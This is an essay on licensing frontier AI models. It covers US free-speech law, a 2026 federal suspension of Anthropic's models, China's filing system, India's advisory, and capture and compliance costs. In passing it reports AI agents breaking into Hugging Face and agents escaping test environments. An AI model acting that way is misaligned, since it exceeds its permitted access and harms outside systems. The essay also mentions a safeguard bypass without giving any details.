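The US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before people may speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but American export rules required him to get a licence. A federal district court agreed with him that his code was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court and left no binding precedent.

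*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that model weights are less likely to have this protection. The appeal judges in Bernstein's case distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Engineers can read and discuss an algorithm, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a human reader. Mark and Scher favour approval rules, and no settled precedent supports their view of weights. Researchers study published weights, so a developer could argue that publishing them communicates something.

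Mark and Scher expect a court to allow an approval system with proper procedures, even if it treated the release of a model as speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court reviewed a Maryland law that required a censor's permission to show a film. It held that such a system must provide a quick decision and prompt review in court, and that the censor must justify any refusal. A licence for AI models that left applicants waiting indefinitely would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. Part of the FRONTIER Act might be vulnerable too, because it does not let courts review a provisional emergency order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A licence for training would probably be safer from challenge than one for publishing weights, because training a model in private communicates nothing.

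Some people have proposed that the government classify dangerous AI research, as it does nuclear research. Mark and Scher think courts would presume such classification unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Some see the rules for government agencies as the greatest legal obstacle to licensing. Courts expect Congress to say so clearly when it gives an agency power over a matter of great economic and political importance. A president therefore probably couldn't base a licence for AI developers on an old law about something else. Even if Congress passed a licensing law, the agency would still have to consult the public before making or changing most rules, and AI could change faster than the rules did. Congress could ease this problem by putting the general duties in the law and letting the agency update the technical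 details, but it would have to define the limits of that power.

### Licensing the company instead

Many of these difficulties come from approving models one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed regulating the company instead, which would avoid some of them. If the company needed a licence, it could qualify once and then release and update its models under supervision, without waiting for approval each time. Inspectors could examine how it guards its weights, uses models internally and responds to warnings. They would not need to decide exactly when an updated model becomes a new product.

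Models would still need to be tested even if a regulator supervised the company, because a well-run company can train a model with a dangerous ability that nobody expected. A regulator could combine the two approaches by licensing the company and keeping the power to stop a particular release, which would limit delays to the few models that cause concern.

The approach also depends on covering the right companies. Both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act combine a compute threshold with the size of the company's budget or revenue. Suppose a start-up with little revenue spends $300 million in total and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's framework would not cover it. The FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, but not to register or hire an auditor.

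Such gaps spare small companies that pose little danger, but they could widen as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. As a result, if a small company learned to build a very dangerous model on a modest budget, Congress would have to pass another law to bring that company under the stricter rules.

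## What happens when a government decides which models may be released?

In 2026, no American statute required a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet in June the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own. China has required official clearance for public chatbots since 2023, and India tried something similar for two weeks in 2024.

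### Five weeks in Washington

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), under which the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early so that these partners can strengthen their defences.

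Trump's AI executive order sets no penalty for declining to participate, and it states that it creates no licensing requirement. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But a compulsory licence would have needed a basis in statute, as Just Security points out, and the order cites none.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to do this, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood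 that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Legally, the letter was a licence requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can notify a company in writing that it needs a licence to export a particular item. So ten days after saying it was not requiring licences to release models, the government required one to export two named models, which had the same practical effect as requiring a licence to release them.

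The legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreigners of every nationality. Export rules can treat showing source code to a foreigner as an export, but someone who uses Fable over the internet sees only its answers, not its code or weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later. Orders this short can cause harm before a judge has time to rule on them.

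By then the government had turned to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked this of an American AI company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was acting at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default.

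The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for public release, and OpenAI launched it the next day.

### Was it voluntary?

A White House official rejected the words "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. There is some support for this account. No law obliged OpenAI to wait, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had offered models for government testing since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes. But a week earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that officials worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the official's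 claim that no permission is granted.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step amounted to a licensing system, but bases its argument on the order of the steps. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its models, so OpenAI could guess what might happen if it refused.

A rough calculation shows how strong that pressure had to be. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13. If each lost day cost the same, OpenAI would expect to save money by complying only if it thought refusing had more than about a two-in-three chance of bringing a similar order. But withdrawing a model that customers already rely on is worse than launching it late. If a day of withdrawal cost three times as much as a day of delay, a one-in-four chance would be enough. A company could therefore comply out of self-interest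 even if it thought the government would probably do nothing.

Developers also face gentler pressures to take part. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that taking part becomes a competitive asset because the government helps choose who gets early access. And because the test is classified, a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Reddy acknowledges that a company might decline, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

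Anthropic clearly could not go ahead without permission after 12 June. OpenAI's case is less certain because it never tried.

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, called the result a licensing system in disguise. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval for AI but considers this arrangement worse in some ways. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and a company can contest them. Here, nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough.

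The Fable case does not quite support Londoño's further conclusion that companies which refuse testing will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. It had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch, and testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. More troublingly, this cooperation gave the company none of the security that normally comes with a licence's restrictions. A restaurant that passes its inspection, for example, can expect to open the next day.

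The government may still have been right to worry. The Center for American Progress allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards before it got its models back, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). These changes may have prevented serious attacks. But Altman did not describe OpenAI's changes, and Londoño notes that Fable's new safeguards switch users to weaker models more often. Outsiders cannot judge whether the extra safety outweighed the drawbacks without knowing what the officials were worried about.

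### A rulebook that few have read

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said the White House had no plans to share every unclassified document with the whole world.

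Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August. According to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which can last 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

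That last rule could matter a great deal, because the July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI used only internally. But the rule applies only during the review, and companies were encouraged to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Their employees may have been using a model for months by then.

The framework excludes models with published weights. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported two views of how this affects smaller developers. One is that avoiding a month's delay could help them catch up. The other is that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also weakens the framework as a safety measure, because Washington is particularly worried about the open models that Chinese companies keep releasing, although those companies would have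 been unlikely to volunteer them for an American review.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the later discussions. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. By 13 October it had not done so, and Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

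Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in early September and soon offered it to government agencies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government, Says Anthropic’s Teresa Carlson*. The June order therefore did not shut the company out for long.

### China's filing system

China's filing requirement works as a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the authorities accept its filing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt, even if the model is dangerous.

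In February 2024 a national standards committee set out how to do the assessment. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of ordinary questions, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Anyone who builds a public service on another company's model must use one that has already been through the process.

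China's standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, but the first risk on its list is content that violates "core socialist values". China has published far more about its test than the United States has about its own, and much of China's test is about censorship. Publishing criteria lets companies know what they must do, but it does not guarantee that the state is protecting the public.

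The system has admitted many providers. The Cyberspace Administration reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and passed 500 later that year. Services that only connect to a model already on the list can use a simpler registration. A determined government can evidently process many applications, although checking answers for forbidden content is easier than testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

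The time it takes to get approval is harder to establish. The rules for filing an algorithm give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but assessing a model can take much longer. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed at first. The reason was unclear, so the company asked its peers what to change, and the whole process took months. So even with a published standard, applicants may have to guess what officials want, and firms with good contacts can guess better.

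The official lists include young companies as well as large firms. The first services to open to the public, at the end of August 2023, included chatbots from Baidu and from young companies such as Baichuan, which was a few months old. Alibaba's followed about two weeks later. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, became two of China's leading developers under these rules. These newcomers all had wealthy backers, so their success does not show that a poorly funded company could do the same. The lists also give no figures for users or revenue, and hundreds of small services could together hold very little of the market.

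### India's two-week experiment

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any under-tested or unreliable AI model, and to label such models as fallible. Shortly before, an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist had angered ministers.

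The ministry defined neither "under-tested" nor "unreliable", and every AI model makes mistakes, so the advisory could have applied to all of them. Entrepreneurs objected immediately. Within days the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and not at start-ups, although the text did not exempt start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required permission.

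India's experiment was too short to show how a permission rule affects safety or competition, but it shows how easily officials can announce one before deciding whom it covers. The ministry put its demand in writing, so critics could object to specific parts of it, and the ministry backed down within two weeks. American companies that had not attended the August briefing could not criticise the framework in the same detail.

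### Favour and retaliation

The American government first restrained two of the leading companies, and each lost sales while weaker competitors carried on. That does not fit a simple story in which incumbents use regulation to keep out rivals. Axios quoted a source who said that any model as capable as Mythos would be treated the same way. If that was the real criterion, the system began with the firms whose models were most likely to harm outsiders, as a safety rule should.

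Leading firms may still gain over time. On the day GPT-5.6 launched publicly, Altman predicted in the interview reported by Smillie that the process would be "much smoother" for the next model because OpenAI now understood it. Companies learn unwritten rules by dealing with officials, which newcomers have not yet done.

Official discretion also creates a danger even without scarcity. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from its best model and sees a 20 per cent chance that officials will suspend it for 19 days. The expected loss is $38 million, and the company would pay up to $28.5 million to reduce the chance to 5 per cent. If it knows suspension depends on a particular safety test, it will spend the money on passing the test. But it may instead drop a lawsuit, hire a minister's former aide or make its model more flattering about the president if it thinks suspension depends on officials'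 goodwill. This could happen without any company leaving the market or any change in prices, so economists looking for the usual signs of rent would miss the problem.

The Center for American Progress gives other hypothetical examples. An administration could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It could also delay one company's model while letting through the model of a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but with an unpublished list of partners and no stated reasons for decisions, it would be difficult to find out.

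Anthropic's case shows that officials can come under suspicion even when they may have had a good reason to act. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

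OpenAI's treatment two weeks later is some evidence for the safety explanation. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, and no published rule explains the difference.

Unwritten criteria also make it easier for companies to use the process against rivals. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to want Fable off the market. But it makes AI models too, and other companies will have noticed that its report, which officials passed on to Anthropic only verbally, was enough to remove another firm's product. A published threshold for how serious a flaw must be would make such reports less useful against competitors.

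Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress would add disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision. Officials have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact hacking test could train its model to do badly on it. Exam boards handle the same problem by keeping the questions secret while publishing the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals process.

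## Would a developer licence entrench the leading companies?

A licence could help the leading AI companies even if officials had no favourites. Complying may take a larger share of a small company's budget, and waiting for approval may hurt a company that has nothing else to sell. The rules may be based on what the leading companies already do, and the regulator may depend on those companies for advice. The United States has no developer licence to study, so most of the evidence comes from the proposals, what happened after a European privacy law took effect, and the companies' lobbying.

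### What would compliance cost?

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes about as much work whether the developer has a million customers or a hundred million. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, certify every year that they have followed their own safety plans, and regularly hire people to try to break into their systems.

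The total cost is uncertain. Suppose a developer needs 30 more staff at $400,000 each, $3 million a year for outside evaluators and $5 million for security tests. That comes to $20 million a year. Protecting a model from foreign spies could cost much more, perhaps $100 million.

The burden then depends on how large a company must be before the rules apply. The table uses the spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, and converts the Act's three-year totals to yearly averages. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes as having revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

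| Developer | AI spending per year | Share taken by a $20 million cost | Share taken by a $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up below every size limit | $30 million | 67% | More than the whole budget |
| Just above the FRONTIER Act's "large" line | $333 million | 6% | 30% |
| Just above Anthropic's spending line | $1 billion | 2% | 10% |
| Just above the FRONTIER Act's "very large" line | $3.3 billion | 0.6% | 3% |
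| A leader spending $20 billion | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A cost of 2 per cent is unlikely to stop a company that can raise $1 billion a year, but a cost of 30 per cent might. Expensive security rules would therefore be hardest on mid-sized challengers if they applied at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold. Without a size threshold, even the cheaper rules would take two-thirds of the start-up's budget.

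Size limits protect start-ups but can discourage them from growing. Suppose a company has AI revenue just under Anthropic's limit of $500 million and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. If crossing the limit costs it $20 million a year, it needs another $100 million in revenue to be as well off as before. It might stay below the limit for a while, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Duties that increased gradually with size would weaken the incentive to do either.

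Fines can also burden small companies more. The FRONTIER Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting and auditing rules. A 30-day violation could cost a company at the lower line 9 per cent of its annual AI spending, but a company at the upper line only 0.9 per cent. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's global revenue. This would spread the burden more evenly and give large companies more reason to comply.

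### Will the rules reach start-ups?

David Sacks warned in an October post, which 24/7 Wall St. republished, that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because of its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reported his further remarks on 30 November.

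Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded it. They came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the start-ups Inflection and Mistral. Anthropic has said that two of its models on the list cost only tens of millions of dollars to train.

The number will probably grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected developers' total computing power and how they would divide it between large and small models. They expected about 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, they expected about 81, with a range of 45 to 148. These figures include models from other countries, and one company may make several of them, so the number of American companies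 would be much smaller.

More importantly, if the bill keeps the size limits in Anthropic's framework, a start-up could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under it until the company passes one of those limits. Most Silicon Valley companies are far below both. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave $100 million as an example of a suitable revenue limit. The current figure is $500 million, which would exempt more small companies and suggests that Anthropic is not trying to burden start-ups.

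Sacks did say "eventually", and a successful start-up may one day earn $500 million. But by then it can afford $20 million. His warning would be much stronger if Congress removed the size limits, or kept them but went on adding duties.

A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimated that only 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a developer just outside that range is roughly a year and a half behind the leader. Newcomers could get fairly close before the rules applied to them. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone builds a bigger one. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon in 2026, an equally capable model from a small company will still be able to do so in 2028, unless defences have improved.

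### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect and use personal data. It took effect in May 2018 and applies to businesses of nearly every size. Economists have since measured how it affected competition.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, websites cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained the most market share.

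Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

Concentration rose because websites stopped using the small suppliers, which could happen without any of them going bankrupt. Websites may have dropped them because they thought the large suppliers were more likely to obey the law. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer with a long record of passing inspections. But a licence could also help unknown companies, because a bank that would never have trusted one might try it if a competent regulator had examined it. The GDPR gave small suppliers no comparable mark of approval when it took effect.

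Janssen and co-authors found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper on 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of available apps, and that launches of new ones fell by half. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successes. Using a market model, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

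That estimate leaves out any privacy people gained. Most apps were available in Europe, so it is also hard to find apps the law did not affect to compare with. Other changes in the store at the time may therefore explain some of the fall.

We can't learn much from either study about how a $20 million cost would affect companies that spend $1 billion. One person can write an app, and even a modest legal bill may be more than the app will ever earn. The results are a better guide to a licence that applied to every AI developer regardless of size, where the main loss might be companies that never started.

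### Why a fair regulator may favour the first applicant

Delay can protect early entrants even if no company influences the regulator. Carpenter, the FDA's historian, showed this in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In Carpenter's model, a regulator gradually learns whether a product is safe. Approval is hard to reverse, so waiting for more evidence is valuable. But the people who want the product press for a decision, and the regulator cares about their complaints.

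The public is most impatient for the first drug for a disease, because patients have no other treatment. A second drug offers them less, so there is less pressure to hurry and the regulator can study it for longer. The first company gets a faster decision and has no competition while the second one waits.

Suppose, for example, that users lose $10 million for every month they wait for the first AI model of a certain kind, but only $2 million for every month they wait for a second, similar model. For either model, each month of study prevents less expected harm than the one before. The first month prevents $20 million of harm, the second $10 million, the third $6.7 million and so on, down to $2 million in the tenth. A regulator that stops when another month would cost users more than the harm it would prevent will study the first model for two months and the second for ten.

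The regulator in this example does what the public would want if competition did not matter. The remedy is to count the benefit of competition too. If a second supplier would cut prices enough to save users another $3 million a month, the cost of delay would rise to $5 million a month, and the review would take four months instead of ten. Replacing the officials or banning them from taking industry jobs would not help, because they have done nothing wrong.

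Carpenter's model may not fit AI well. Drugs can stay on the market for decades, whereas a newer AI model may overtake the first one within months, so a head start is worth less. The regulator may also learn from the first review how to test such models, which would make the second review faster. Being first can also be a disadvantage. In June 2026, the government suspended Anthropic's models and left weaker ones on the market.

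The same delay can also harm some companies more than others. During a six-month review, an established developer keeps selling its existing model, while a start-up that spends $300 million a year and has no other product needs $150 million to cover its costs before it earns anything. But if the rules cover only the most advanced models, the delay slows the leaders and gives the companies behind them time to catch up.

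Long queues would make these problems worse. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, or about 68 new ones a year. The 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528, depending mainly on investment and how many developers can afford to compete. If all the new models needed approval and the regulator could review 20 a year, 145 would be waiting by 2030, more than seven years' work. The regulator could keep up with the 14 to 16 a year that a moving threshold would cover. Licensing companies instead of models would also avoid most of the queue, although new companies would still have to wait for their first licence.

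### Rules modelled on the leaders' own practice

A regulator writing safety rules will naturally look at what careful companies already do. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer's safety plan must describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches, including the industry's own. The leading companies have had the most opportunity to develop such approaches and persuade others to accept them.

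A licence that requires what a leading company already does can give that company an advantage. If it already spends $20 million a year on a type of testing, a law requiring that testing adds nothing to its costs, while a newcomer has to find another $20 million. The leader gains this advantage even if the testing is useless. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that large companies may want the law to match their existing practices because this spares them further investment and makes their competitors meet the same standard.

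California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a possible example. It requires frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and Anthropic had published its own Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Anthropic said it supported the law partly because the law exempts smaller companies and lets developers choose how to carry out their safety measures. A newcomer can therefore write a plan that suits its own business instead of copying Anthropic's, but the same flexibility also lets it write a weak one.

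Rules that require a result are usually easier for newcomers to meet than rules that require a method. A regulator might insist that a developer employ a security team of 50 because the leading companies do. Or it might hire skilled hackers to try to steal the model, and require the developer to keep them out. A start-up with ten employees and a clever design could meet the second requirement but not the first. But when nobody knows how to test for a danger, results are harder to specify, and regulators may have little choice but to copy the methods of the most experienced companies.

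Copying the leading companies can benefit the public, for example when one of them has found a good way to stop its agents from escaping a test environment. Copying is riskier when a rule fixes the method permanently, because a newcomer that discovers a cheaper or safer method cannot use it.

### Who advises the regulator?

Regulatory capture can happen without bribes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who know little about a technology seek advice from people who understand it, and that the best-informed people often work for dominant companies. Officials may come to share those companies' views because they rarely hear from anyone else with the same knowledge. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, its developers know far more about it than the government does, and a few companies control most of the resources.

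Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. By this definition, neither a good rule that companies influenced nor a bad rule that a government wrote without their influence counts as capture. In early 2024, they interviewed experts from government, universities and other organisations, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important way for companies to shape policy. Most did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy.

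The experts interviewed were mostly worried about rules being too weak or absent. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition. One of those experts thought that developers were not yet trying to keep out rivals because they had not learned to make money from their products. That reason has become much weaker since 2024, now that the proposals have to distinguish between companies by hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The seventeen interviews are useful for identifying practices to look for, but they can't establish how common any practice is.

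The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a more recent analysis of news articles, which found 27 patterns of what the researchers call corporate capture. News articles are good evidence that companies try to shape the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would have been better without their influence.

Other industries might capture an AI regulator as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions schools, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies, all of which could lose business to AI. A licensing board under pressure from lawyers might refuse permission for a safe model that gives good legal advice, which would harm both large and small AI developers. The paper also notes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking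 new barriers to entry.

### What have the companies lobbied for?

In 2026 the leading companies often disagreed about which rules to support. If they had mainly wanted to shut out newcomers, they would likely have agreed on rules that they could afford to follow and newcomers couldn't.

The Massachusetts senate passed a bill that would make AI developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic and AI safety groups such as Encode supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI suggested annual audits, as in an Illinois bill, and warned against "fragmented oversight" by different states.

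The money at stake seems too small to explain this split. If an evaluation cost $3 million, the Massachusetts rule would cost $6 million a year more than an annual audit, which is trivial for all three companies. They may care more about the risk of leaks or embarrassing findings. Anthropic could also have an advantage if it already does more of the required work, but it would gain mostly at the expense of OpenAI and Google. The bill may still unintentionally burden smaller developers.

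Later in September, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that it was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when opposing all oversight would have been hard to defend. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. A company could support it because it wanted safer AI, because it expected some regulation anyway, or because it preferred one annual federal audit to three evaluations a year in Massachusetts.

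Anthropic's record is mixed too. On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft bill that Sacks criticised. Safety advocates attacked it for the opposite reason. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sided with Anthropic in Massachusetts, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

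Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right. A bill that imposed paperwork on many companies but made it hard to stop any model would benefit a leading company, because it would raise smaller rivals' costs and leave the leader free to release what it liked. Whether the draft would do this depends largely on its size limits, since paperwork that applies only to billion-dollar companies is not much of a barrier to start-ups.

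Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, offered a more innocent explanation. He said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas in legislative form, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so others could assume that Anthropic would accept those terms. Anthropic said that the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

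The lobbying record therefore gives little support to the idea of a united campaign to exclude start-ups. It fits better with the concern most of the experts had in 2024, that companies would try to soften the rules that applied to them. However, Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public, so their public positions may not reveal everything.

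### Does self-interest make a rule bad?

In the late 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It expected to sell the replacements. The limits protected the ozone layer whatever DuPont's motives were.

The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors. To judge whether the laws were good, one would need to know how much people drank and what harm followed, not just that bootleggers profited.

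An incumbent's support is still weak evidence in favour of a rule. If a company supports 80 per cent of the rules that would help the public and 80 per cent of those that would not, its support for a rule should not change anyone's opinion of it. Opposition from critics who would benefit from having no rule is similarly weak evidence against one. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a former official, and investors in start-ups have their own reasons to oppose compliance costs. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

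Motives are most useful for deciding which details to check. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would favour flat fees and fines, low size thresholds for regulation, and mandatory methods it already uses. The FRONTIER Act has flat maximum fines, but it spares small companies most of its duties. A company that wanted protection from the regulator would favour high standards of proof and weak state laws, and critics found both in Anthropic's draft.

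Supporters of a licence can point out that the cost of training already keeps most people out. One economist told Wei and colleagues that worries about regulatory barriers don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Adding 2 per cent to that cost would change little. Supporters can add that a licence is meant to exclude some companies, just as safety rules stop a small airline from skipping maintenance to compete with a large one. If a company can't afford to protect a dangerous model from theft, the thieves can use it to attack other people.

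Opponents can reply that the cost of training won't always be such a barrier. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP was once at the frontier, but by 2025 some companies could train one for tens of millions of dollars. At that price, $20 million in compliance costs could determine whether a company enters the market. Start-ups would then depend on Congress to keep the exemptions up to date. The R Street Institute has published a commentary warning that well-meant safeguards can "double as moats", in a market where business customers already complain that changing AI suppliers is expensive.

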